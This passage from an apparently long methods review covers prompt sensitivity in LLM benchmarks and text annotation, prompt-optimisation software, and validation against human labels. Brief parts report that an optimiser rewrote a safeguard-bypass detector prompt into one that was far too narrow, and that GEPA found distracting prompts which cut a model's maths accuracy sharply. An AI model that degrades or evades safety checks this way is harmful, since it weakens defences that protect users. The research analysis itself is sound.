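| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On GPQA, the order of the models still changed a good deal when the judge scored the answers. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because they were so far ahead of the open ones that they rarely changed places with them. A high rank correlation can therefore reflect large differences between the models as much as stable answers.

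The MATH result shows that a program can score answers as well as a judge can. The program simplifies each expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. But the MATH templates differ very little, mostly in headings such as "Problem" and "Task" and in the choice of demonstrations, so this benchmark was an easy test of robustness to wording.

Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Scoring with an LLM judge reduced its standard deviation across prompts from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Such a large change in an older model suggests that the low variation under an LLM judge is not simply a result of newer models coping better with reworded prompts. Much of the older evidence that wording causes serious error comes from models of that generation, so the scoring method may explain part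 of that error.

### Prompts that leave out the task

Pecher and colleagues attribute the scoring problem to prompts that don't name the task or the labels. The model has to infer both, and small changes in layout can change what it infers. They list the formatting study by Sclar and colleagues among those that used such prompts.

To test this, Pecher and colleagues compared ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible labels, on three datasets and three sizes of Llama model. With the fuller prompts, the standard deviation across prompts for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU fell from 14.4 points to 0.6, and accuracy rose from 44% to 57%. But for the 3-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points.

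Demonstrations were more dependable, especially in models trained to follow instructions. With two examples per label, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 85% to 95% on film reviews, and the standard deviation fell from 4.0 to 0.4 points. Part of its advantage over the base version may come from the presence of these public datasets in its training data.

Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors. In the middle layers, the classifiers found the correct label almost as well with bare prompts as with full ones. The information was apparently present, but the model failed to turn it into the right output. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a classifier trained on correct labels can extract information that the model would never use by itself.

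Studies that used complete instructions, such as those of Mizrahi and colleagues, still found that prompt wording affected results. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge these findings but note that the studies often made larger changes to the prompt.

### Texts that divide people

A good scoring program can't determine which label is right. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated annotation tasks from 14 published political science studies to see whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. They took 100 texts from each study and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether a UN speech presents climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, coded the same texts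 from the same codebooks without discussing them.

Agreement among the three human coders varied widely by task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, about chance level, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. One difficulty with emotive rhetoric was deciding whether to count the thanks and praise customary in parliamentary speeches.

Models also agreed less with people in the studies where people agreed less with each other. In the seven studies where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model except Mistral 7B. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the models.

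Nakamura and colleagues then estimated, for each text, the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. In the studies with higher human agreement, this estimate averaged 7.5% for texts on which all three people agreed and 25% for texts on which they disagreed. In the other studies, the figures were 8.5% and 24%.

Disagreement between models is therefore about three times as common on texts that the human coders disagreed on. But the three coders were unanimous on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts, and multiplying the rates by the numbers of texts shows that these unanimous texts account for about 45% of all disagreement between models. Some of them may be ambiguous in ways the coders didn't notice. Even so, ambiguity that shows up in human disagreement could explain only about half of the models' disagreement.

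Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 workers to code 20 texts per study, the ten that had divided the models least and the ten that had divided them most. On the same disagreement measure, the workers scored 0.24 for the easier texts and 0.38 for the harder ones. Five political scientists with relevant expertise also coded 20 texts from one of two studies, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on the easier texts and 60% on the harder ones.

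Ambiguity could explain these patterns, but so could difficulty. A text with only one defensible label can still confuse people and models if it is long or requires specialist knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues tried to predict disagreement from six general features of the texts, including length, rare words, hedging and negation. Only length was clearly associated with disagreement, and only among people. They suggest that disagreement arises from how a passage relates to a particular coding rule, which general features of language do not capture.

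### Clarifying the codebook

A more direct test is to change the labelling rules and keep the texts the same. For a study of advice to US presidents during Cold War crises, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a fuller codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. The three coders and all 13 models then relabelled the same texts.

Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for small models to apply.

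The human coders' improvement is hard to interpret because they had written the new codebook and had already seen the texts. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement is better evidence. Crowd workers also did better with the new codebook. Alpha was 0.05 in the group with the original and 0.36 in a separate group with the new one. However, these groups had only ten and 12 people, and the experiment concerns only one study.

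The initial codebooks could have been much better. Most of the original studies did not publish theirs, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the articles and then corrected the drafts. Each definition or rule could have at most ten words. To check that their findings did not depend on these short codebooks, they ran three more tasks with detailed codebooks by other scholars. Models again disagreed more on texts that the three coders had disagreed on. In the two studies with several original coders, models also disagreed more on texts that those coders had disagreed on, although in one study the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

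### Sixty-four versions of each prompt

Nakamura and colleagues also varied the prompt by switching six components on or off in every combination, which gave 64 prompts per study. They ran every prompt on seven open models, then used a regression to estimate how much each component changed the models' average agreement with the three human coders.

| Component | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
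|---|---|
| Rules for yes, no and borderline cases | +3.1 |
| Keywords and alternative names for the label | +1.6 |
| Assigned role | +1.3 |
| Short definition of the concept | +0.6 |
| Request to reason step by step | +0.6 |
| Description of the original paper and its data | +0.3 |

The classification rules, which settle doubtful cases, helped most. The background context in the last row, which gave the paper's research question, its main findings and the source of the texts, had almost no average effect on agreement. It may still have changed many labels, because changes towards and away from the human labels cancel out in the average.

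Across the 64 prompts, most models' labels were less stable on texts that people disagreed about. For GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies with higher human agreement, two prompts gave different labels about 4% of the time on texts where people agreed and 17% of the time on texts where they disagreed. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern. The exception was Mistral 7B, with about 19% on texts where people agreed and 17% on texts where they disagreed. Ambiguity cannot explain why Mistral's labels were just as unstable on clear texts, so a weak model remains a separate cause of sensitivity to prompt wording.

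### Reporting a range when ambiguity remains

Some texts will stay ambiguous under any usable codebook, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. Suppose the researcher with 10,000 speeches finds 1,500 of them ambiguous, and the model labels 4,600 of the others RIGHT. The share of right-wing speeches is then between 46%, if none of the ambiguous speeches counts as right-wing, and 61%, if all of them do.

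She could get this range without reading every speech. Several models label the full collection, and the speeches they disagree on give a first estimate of which are ambiguous. She then reviews a random sample herself to correct that estimate. In its basic form, the range assumes that the clear speeches are labeled correctly, so it does not cover errors that all the models share. It can also become too wide to be useful if many speeches are ambiguous.

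Running one model repeatedly is a cheaper way to find ambiguous texts, but it works only for some models. Over ten runs at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people disagreed about and 11% of the others. The two Gemma 3 models hardly changed their labels on either kind of text.

### Stable averages and changing answers

The main objection to the scoring argument is that it relies on average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues found evidence of this in a human check. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions across the six benchmarks, but for only 52% on GPQA.

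The difference is clearest on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge hardly varied between templates, yet seven of the 50 sampled questions switched between right and wrong at least once. More answers may have changed, since two different wrong answers receive the same verdict. But a question counts as changed even if its verdict differs on only one of the 12 templates. Agreement across templates was high for the six benchmarks together, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81.

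Stable averages can also hide changed verdicts when a model judges other models' answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) changed the instructions for a judge that decides which of two answers is better. When the criteria put accuracy first, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns with unchanged instructions, while the overall score barely moved. When the judge had to answer without reasoning and several other instructions were missing, that share was 28.2 points higher than in the reruns, but the overall score fell by only 4.09 points.

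In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh measures how much of this instability an average conceals. The calculation compares two gaps:

local gap = average over examples of (best score − worst score across templates)

global gap = best template's average score − worst template's average score

interaction fraction = 1 − global gap ÷ local gap

In the earlier example of ten texts, prompts A and B are equally accurate but differ on four texts, so the local gap is 0.4, the global gap is 0 and the interaction fraction is 100%. If prompt B made A's two errors as well as its own two, it would be no more accurate than A on any text, so both gaps would be 0.2 and the fraction would be 0.

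Across 11 datasets and four small models from the Llama and Qwen families, the interaction fraction averaged 54%. Sadrieh describes this as the share of per-example variability that comes from the interaction between phrasing and example, but it is a ratio of best-to-worst gaps, so it is not comparable with percentages of variance such as Messing's. It exceeded 70% on two demanding language tasks and was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did consistently badly. The average was lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 66% to 41% for Qwen. When the fraction is high, picking the template with the best average helps little, because each template fails on different examples.

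Sadrieh's results also complicate the claim that log-likelihood scoring exaggerates sensitivity, because the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller under log-likelihood scoring than under a measure of word overlap with the generated answer. Log-likelihood scoring can also hide sensitivity, since the correct option can remain the most probable of those offered even when the model would write something different. The models had also just been trained to give short answers in the expected format, which probably removed many of the mismatches that Hua and colleagues encountered.

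### Training models to ignore phrasing

Sadrieh tries to remove the instability by changing the model. When a model is trained on several phrasings of the same example, each phrasing produces its own proposed adjustments to the parameters. For 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, so they partly cancel out.

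Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, picks the direction with the greater total weight for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments from phrasings that agree with that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random instead. Both methods roughly halved the variation in scores per example on the two smallest models. They did not have this advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained with a less resource-intensive method that adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

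More consistent answers are not always more accurate. In one example that Sadrieh inspected, the retrained model gave the same wrong answer under every template. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which users of commercial models don't have.

### Judges and questions without an answer key

The judge that Hua and colleagues used is itself a language model with a prompt. Replacing it with GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same accuracies. But the choice of judge can change how sensitive a model appears, even on a simple matching task. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

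Other tests varied the judge's prompt directly. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses 880 items and 25 judge models to compare each judge's agreement with itself across rewordings and across repeated runs. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered rating scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in five of 20 cases.

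These results cast only limited doubt on the conclusions of Hua and colleagues, because their judge had a reference answer to compare with. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' majority verdicts, with a kappa of 0.92 over all six benchmarks. Annotation tasks usually have no reference answer. A judge could still convert "This speech leans right, although it defends the health service" to RIGHT, but it would have to interpret the speech and the codebook itself to decide whether RIGHT was correct.

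Ambiguity does not fully account for unstable judgements either. In the test by Subasic and colleagues, the same rewordings changed people's ratings much less than the models'. If the rewordings had only exposed ambiguous cases, people's ratings should have changed about as much as the models' did.

Questions with known answers may also be a poor guide to how prompt wording affects interpretive work. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026, *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*) compared three tests of knowledge with three surveys of political opinions and values, using four families of open models. They ran all models at temperature zero and converted relabelled answers back to the original letters, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same choice. The share of prompt variants that produced a question's most common answer averaged 0.849 for the knowledge tests and 0.787 for the surveys.

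Paraphrasing alone gave 0.938 and 0.888, and replacing single words with synonyms gave 0.938 and 0.933. When only the wording changes, the difference between the two kinds of question is therefore real but small. Opinion surveys are also an imperfect substitute for annotation, because the model gives its own position and has no codebook to follow.

Reordering the answer options produced by far the lowest consistency, at 0.485 for the knowledge tests and 0.328 for the surveys. These figures may depend on the scoring. If Kamal and colleagues compared the letters chosen rather than the answers behind them, a model that kept choosing the same answer would look inconsistent whenever that answer moved to another letter. Without the reordering tests, average consistency is 0.91 for the knowledge tests and 0.86 for the surveys.

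## The view that software should search for the prompt

A researcher cannot tell by reading two prompts which one will label speeches more accurately. She has to run both on texts with known labels. Some computer scientists conclude that software should search for the prompt instead, an approach usually called prompt optimisation. A program can write and test hundreds of prompts in the time she needs for a few. It can also repeat the search for each new model, which is useful if, as Sclar and colleagues found, a format that suits one model often does not suit another.

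Supporters of search also argue that it can help when a codebook is vague. If a few hundred labelled speeches show where the coders drew the line between left and right, software may be able to infer the missing rules and add them to the prompt.

### What the software maximises

Suppose the researcher has n speeches with labels she trusts. Let xᵢ be a speech, yᵢ its correct label, and M(p, xᵢ) the model's answer when it gets the speech with prompt p. A score function s gives 1 if the answer matches the correct label and 0 if it does not. The software looks for the prompt p* with the highest average score:

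p* = argmax over p of (1/n) × Σ s(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

The method changes only the text of the prompt, not the model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models that users cannot retrain. For other tasks, s can be a different measure, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference summary.

The average on these n speeches only estimates accuracy on the thousands without labels, so studies usually split the labelled examples three ways. The software uses a training set to write candidate prompts and a validation set to choose among them. The researchers then measure the chosen prompt's accuracy on a held-out test set, which should play no part in the search.

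### Writing and testing candidates

No program can try every possible text, so the methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates. The simplest method generates many candidates and ranks them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach as Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). The software gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs, prompts it for an instruction that would produce those outputs, and repeats this until it has about 50 candidates. It tests them all on a small sample of the training examples, drops the weakest, and tests the rest on further examples until only a few remain. It then scores those few on the whole training set and selects the best.

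Most of the benefit came from testing more candidate prompts. Accuracy on six tasks rose as Zhou and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 128, with diminishing returns. They gained little more by asking the model for variations on the best candidates and testing those.

APE does not use the model's mistakes to write better prompts. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, added this in a method called ProTeGi, which repeats four steps:

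1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the wrong answers.
2. Show a language model four errors at a time and ask why the prompt could have led to them.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the prompt to fix each problem, and to paraphrase the rewritten versions.
4. Test the new prompts on small samples, spend more tests on those that look promising, and keep the best four for the next round.

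In Pryzant and colleagues' tests, scores on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds of search. They suggest that the prompts then began to fit the training examples too closely or that the search got stuck.

Their examples also show how a rewrite can change the task. One starting prompt asked whether a text was hate speech. After an error on a sarcastic comment about the treatment of Muslims, the model proposed a different question, whether the text targets people because of their religion, gender or other characteristics. Another prompt was meant to detect attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards, and the misclassified message was a request for common child-grooming techniques. The rewritten prompt asked whether messages were related to child grooming. Testing should eliminate that version because it would miss most other attacks. But a redefinition that fits most of the labelled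 examples could survive, and the researcher would then be measuring a different concept.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, extended the search to demonstrations. Their method, MIPRO, and its successor MIPROv2 are part of DSPy, a software framework for building pipelines of language-model calls. MIPRO first runs the pipeline on training examples and saves the runs that end in a good answer as possible demonstrations. A language model then writes candidate instructions after reading a summary of the data, a description of the pipeline and some of the successful runs. Finally, MIPRO tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination. MIPROv2's "heavy" setting uses 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations,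 which gives 324 combinations for a pipeline with one prompt.

Optimised demonstrations usually helped more than optimised instructions. The exception was a question-answering task with special rules for how to write each type of answer, such as a person, place or date. Llama 3 8B scored 6% on this task with the starting prompt, 10% with optimised demonstrations, 15% with optimised instructions and 23% with both. The starting prompt stated the rules, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues warn that their software could not infer all the rules of a complex task without a handwritten prompt to start from. On a heart-disease task whose starting prompt gave no criteria for the diagnosis, searching for better instructions did not help. This evidence suggests that someone still has to write the codebook, though search can improve it.

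GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines criticism of errors with a different rule for choosing which prompt to revise (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The software runs a prompt on three training examples and collects the answers, the scores and any written feedback. For a search task, the feedback might list the documents that the model failed to find. A language model uses all this to rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

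A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score can get stuck making small changes to one idea. GEPA instead keeps each prompt that achieves the best score on at least one validation item, unless another prompt does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A is right on items 1 to 8 out of ten, and prompt B is right on items 1 to 4, 9 and 10. B's average is only 60%, against 80% for A, but B may contain a rule that A lacks. Counting ties, A has the best score on eight items and B on six, so GEPA picks A for the next revision with a probability of 8/14 and B with a probability of 6/14. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this selection method gave an average gain of 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

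### One prompt through thirteen steps

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRACE, a method that searches for better prompts automatically. GRACE writes one new prompt at a time, using three correct and three incorrect answers, and accepts it only if the validation score improves. After five rejections in a row, it shortens the prompt and removes overly specific rules.

The task was to decide whether a short text (the premise) supports a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the table below, "entailment" means the premise supports the hypothesis.

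| Step | Content of the prompt | Score (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read both texts and choose contradiction, neutral or entailment | 89.3 | Starting prompt |
| 1 | Adds: analyse explicit statements, the speaker's perspective and what pronouns refer to | 91.1 | Accepted |
| 2 | Explains the labels, and separates facts from hypotheticals, opinions and questions | 92.9 | Accepted |
| 3 | Adds implicit meaning, for example in conditional clauses | 94.6 | Accepted |
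| 4 | Adds rules about opinions and about who is speaking | 92.9 | Rejected |
| 5 | Adds stricter rules about beliefs, conditionals and pronouns | 91.1 | Rejected |
| 9 | Shortened to a general request to analyse explicit and implicit meaning | 94.6 | Compressed |
| 13 | Adds beliefs, hypotheticals and conditionals, with a criterion for each label | 96.4 | Accepted |

The accepted revisions resemble improvements to a codebook, in that they clarify the labels and add instructions for typical hard cases. ProTeGi's prompts for the same task grew much longer and more specific. Their scores rose from 89.3% to 94.6% in the first round but had fallen to 91.1% by the sixth.

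These differences are small in absolute terms. All the percentages are multiples of 1/56, so each of the first three revisions got exactly one more text right, and the whole search raised the number of correct answers from 50 to 54. A prompt that is no better in general could easily get one more text right by luck. Shi and colleagues call these validation scores, but the test set had 56 texts and the validation set had 65. If GRACE used these scores to accept and reject prompts, the test set was not held out.

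### The gains that developers report

| Method | Model | Compared with | Tasks | Reported result | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | InstructGPT | Human-written instructions | 24 short language tasks | 81% against 75%, averaged over the middle half of results | About 50 candidates per task |
| ProTeGi | GPT-3.5 | Engineers' quick first drafts | 4 classification tasks | F1 score 15.3% higher on average | Up to 50 evaluations per candidate |
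| MIPRO | Llama 3 8B | Unoptimised pipelines | 7 tasks, including question answering and classification | 10 to 48 points higher | Equivalent of 20 to 50 passes through the training set |
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B | Simple starting prompts | 6 tasks, including question answering and mathematics | 45.2 to 54.9 on average | 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task |
| GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini | Simple starting prompts | The same 6 tasks | 53.0 to 65.2 on average | $86 in total |
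| GRACE | DeepSeek-V3 | Short task instructions | 5 difficult reasoning tasks | 77.5% to 94.1% on average | 80 prompts per task |

The F1 score combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are right.

Most of these comparisons start from weak prompts. In one of GEPA's question-answering pipelines, the prompt for writing a search query was a single line that named the input and output fields. The optimised version explained the purpose of the query, gave examples and listed mistakes to avoid. A person who knew the task could have written much of this, so the gain over the single line does not show how prompt search compares with a careful codebook.

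Some of MIPRO's largest gains may reflect the scoring problems discussed earlier. The unoptimised heart-disease pipeline scored only 26.8%, although guessing between two labels would give 50%, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not use. Optimised demonstrations raised the score to 79.2%, and they may have fixed the format as well as the reasoning.

Two of the reported results also benefit from picking the prompt by its test performance. Pryzant and colleagues report the highest test score among the final candidates, and Shi and colleagues report the best test result among the prompts that did best in validation. In practice, a researcher has to choose one prompt before seeing the test scores.

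Search can also make a prompt worse. In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on three of the six tasks, including competition mathematics, where it fell from 27.3% to 20.0%. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered the same model's score from 36.9% to 28.2% on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions about the form of an answer.

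GRACE's results suggest which tasks gain the most from prompt search. On the TREC questions, which Liu also used, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 94.2% at a cost of $2.80. On medical exam questions, it rose only from 84.75% to 86.5%. The TREC gain was probably larger because labelled examples reveal the conventions behind its unclear categories, whereas the examples that fit in a prompt can't teach a model much medicine.

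The same software can also search for harmful wording. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded GEPA for lowering GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition without contradicting the task or removing any necessary information. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The drop shows that a fairly recent model can be very sensitive to its prompt, but it was also a formatting failure, because most responses ended with a literal copy of the placeholder for the final answer, which anyone reading the raw output would notice at once.

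### When search can tell prompts apart

Search depends on noticing that one prompt is better than another. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show when this is possible. Take N prompts and a single item, and let the model answer M times with each prompt. Prompt n has a true probability pₙ of producing a correct answer, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. The measured scores vary from prompt to prompt, and the expected variance is:

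(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is the variance between responses to the same prompt, which is noise. The second is the variance between prompts, which the search must detect.

Suppose two prompts have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the model answers ten times with each. The noise term is ¼ × (0.24 + 0.25)/10, or about 0.012, which is about five times the prompt term of 0.0025. The worse prompt will score higher about a quarter of the time. Collecting 100 answers per prompt would cut the noise term to about 0.0012, but at ten times the cost. With true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and ten answers each, the noise term is 0.0075 and the prompt term is 0.09, so the better prompt is easy to identify.

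Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to measure the differences between 16 prompts and the noise, with 128 answers per item. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on training items for IFBench, but smaller on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to write better prompts for another copy whose weights stayed fixed. This worked on IFBench but not on AIME, and GEPA showed the same pattern.

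Adding labelled items reduces the noise in proportion to 1/(K × M) for K items, but it can also reduce the variance between prompts, because each prompt's score is averaged over all K items and differences can cancel out. Suppose prompt A has a 90% chance of success on the first problem and 50% on the second, and prompt B has the reverse. On either problem alone, the variance between prompts is 0.04. Over both, each prompt averages 70% and the variance is zero. The search then can't detect that either prompt contains something useful, even if a third prompt could combine their strengths. On AIME, this cancellation outweighed the reduction in noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio fell as the set grew. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one item tended to help with others, and the ratio stayed about constant.

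Gao and colleagues therefore propose training only on the few items where the prompts' results differ most. When the search used all 30 problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 barely changed, from 47.0% to 47.2%. When it used two selected problems, accuracy rose to 54.0%, and the resulting prompt also helped on other competitions.

The proposed fix is less reliable than the explanation of the problem. A second pair of selected problems gave 50.1%, and single problems gave 47.8% and 45.0%. The best result for a smaller Qwen model was only 1.4 points above its starting score. On IFBench, training on all 64 items raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on one selected item raised it only to 35.4%.

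In annotation, search should have more success adding missing rules to a prompt than rewording it. A missing rule, such as how to code support for defence subsidies, affects many speeches in the same way, so adding it should improve results on most of them. Rewording alone is more likely to help with some speeches and hurt with others, as Sadrieh found on several datasets.

### A trusted score and enough labels

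Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation between responses, but a prompt's score on a small set of labelled texts still depends partly on chance. If 50 prompts were all truly 80% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best of them would typically score about 88% on 100 texts. Real prompts share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but detecting it still requires labelled texts that the search did not use.

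The published experiments used more labeled examples than many annotation projects have. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 for training and 500 for development. GEPA typically used 150 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, and most of its runs were for validation. By comparison, Nakamura and colleagues coded 100 texts per study by hand.

The labels also have to be reliable. Where human coders agree only at chance level, as they did on emotive rhetoric, software could still find the prompt that best reproduces one coder's labels, but that prompt would be fitted to the coder's habits. A high score would then be little evidence that the concept is clear enough to measure.

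A flawed score function causes similar trouble, because the search selects whichever prompts score highest. When Zhou and colleagues searched for prompts that made answers more truthful, some of the winning prompts led the model to reply "No comment", which the automatic scorer counted as truthful. They had to reward informative answers as well. The problem is especially likely with summaries. Shi and colleagues optimised summarisation prompts using a score based on word overlap with a reference, and a prompt can raise such a score by making summaries match the references' length and phrasing without making them more accurate.

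## The view that validation matters more than the prompt

Some researchers, many of them statisticians or quantitative social scientists, would use human labels to check the results rather than to search for a better prompt. They accept any reasonable prompt, measure how the model's labels differ from those of careful human coders, and correct the final estimate for the difference.

Their argument starts from what the labels are for. The researcher with 10,000 speeches usually wants to estimate a share, or a difference between parties, rather than the position of any one speech. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, assume that she could name a measurement procedure she would trust if she had unlimited time, usually reading every text herself. The model's labels are a quicker substitute, and she can't tell from them alone how much they differ from her own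 reading. Trying more prompts doesn't solve this, because different prompts can produce the same wrong labels.

### Freezing the prompt before the test

The simplest check is to finish the prompt and then run it, unchanged, on human-labelled texts that were not used to write it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend splitting the labelled texts three ways, as in prompt search. The researcher uses 10–20% of them to draft and revise prompts, and makes no more edits after that. She then uses 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidates and the remaining 20–30% to test the best one.

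Their example shows why the drafting stage is worthwhile. The task was to score the specificity of students' study goals from 0 to 2. On ten conversations, an early prompt matched the expert score three times and was one point too high seven times, for an alpha of 0.22. The model's explanations suggested that it was also rewarding goals for being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities from specificity. After several revisions, alpha reached 0.89.

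If the same conversations guide the revisions and supply the final score, that score will tend to be too high. One reason is that the highest-scoring of several prompts has usually been lucky, as in the earlier case of 50 equally good prompts. The other is that revisions get tailored to the examples being scored. A rule added to fix three mislabelled speeches will probably raise the score on those three, whatever it does to the rest of the collection. Neither problem requires any change to the model's parameters, so both can occur even with a model that someone else trained.

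The precision of even a clean test depends on its size. A measured accuracy of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points with 100 texts and 3 points with 400. If the researcher dislikes the result and revises the prompt again, she needs newly labeled texts for the next test. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what level of agreement the planned analysis requires, so that she knows when to stop revising.

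### Estimating accuracy over many prompts

A frozen prompt is only one of many that she could have written. Prompt stability scoring, described earlier, measures how much the labels vary across such prompts. Measuring how much their accuracy varies can take many more steps, since testing 100 prompts on 400 labelled texts can require 40,000 model calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the accuracy of every prompt from a small fraction of those calls.

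The combinations form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each text. A cell contains 1 if the prompt gets the text right and 0 if it doesn't. PromptEval tests a random selection of cells, balanced so that every prompt and every text gets about the same number of tests. It then fits a model from educational testing, in which prompts take the place of students and texts take the place of exam questions:

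P(prompt i is right on text j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the quality of the prompt and βⱼ is the difficulty of the text. A prompt with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of being right on a text with β = 1, and a prompt with θ = 1 has a 50% chance. Estimating difficulty separately keeps a prompt from looking bad just because it was tested on hard texts. Maia Polo and colleagues also included features of the prompts, such as punctuation or a numerical representation of the wording, so that results for one prompt help estimate similar ones.

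PromptEval fills the untested cells with these predicted probabilities and averages each row. The researcher can then find the median or any other percentile of the 100 estimated accuracies. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95th percentile to gauge what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th to gauge what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, they estimated the percentiles for 100 prompts accurately with only as many tests as it takes to run two prompts in full. Usually 200 tests were enough to estimate the median, but estimating the extreme percentiles took more.

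The basic equation has no term for prompts that suit some texts and not others, a pattern Sadrieh found to be common. Predictions for single cells may therefore be poor even where the row averages are good. PromptEval reduces the number of model calls needed but not the number of human labels, which are usually the more expensive part of an annotation project.

The method does not need correct answers if the researcher only wants to know how much the output varies. Maia Polo and colleagues used it on a judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared four models under 100 versions of its instructions. They needed only about 2% of the possible evaluations to estimate how the scores were distributed. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the versions. A researcher could use the same method to estimate how the share of speeches classified as right-wing varies over 100 prompts, but she would not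 learn whether the true share lies within that range.

### What averaging over prompts leaves in place

She could also combine the prompts, by averaging their estimates or by taking the majority label for each speech. The error in the share from prompt v is b + dᵥ, where b is the average error over all the prompts she might have used and dᵥ is the extra error from prompt v. Averaging the estimates from V independently written prompts divides the typical size of the extra error by √V but leaves b unchanged. If b is 4 points and dᵥ is typically 3, averaging nine prompts reduces the extra error to about 1 point, but the estimate is still about 4 points too high.

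Voting on single texts has the same limit, as Liu noted. If three prompts each mislabel 10% of the texts and their errors are unrelated, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three mislabel the same texts, the majority label is wrong 10% of the time.

However, voting can remove some bias by reducing random errors in yes-or-no labels, which don't always cancel out when the labels are used to estimate a share. Suppose 10% of the speeches mention a wealth tax and a random 10% of all labels are wrong. The model would flag 18% of the speeches, because there are far more negative speeches than positive ones to mislabel. Majority voting over three prompts with unrelated errors lowers this to about 12%. Voting probably would not have fixed Fang and colleagues' early prompt, because paraphrases with the same gap in the instructions would repeat the mistake.

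### Correcting a share with 400 human labels

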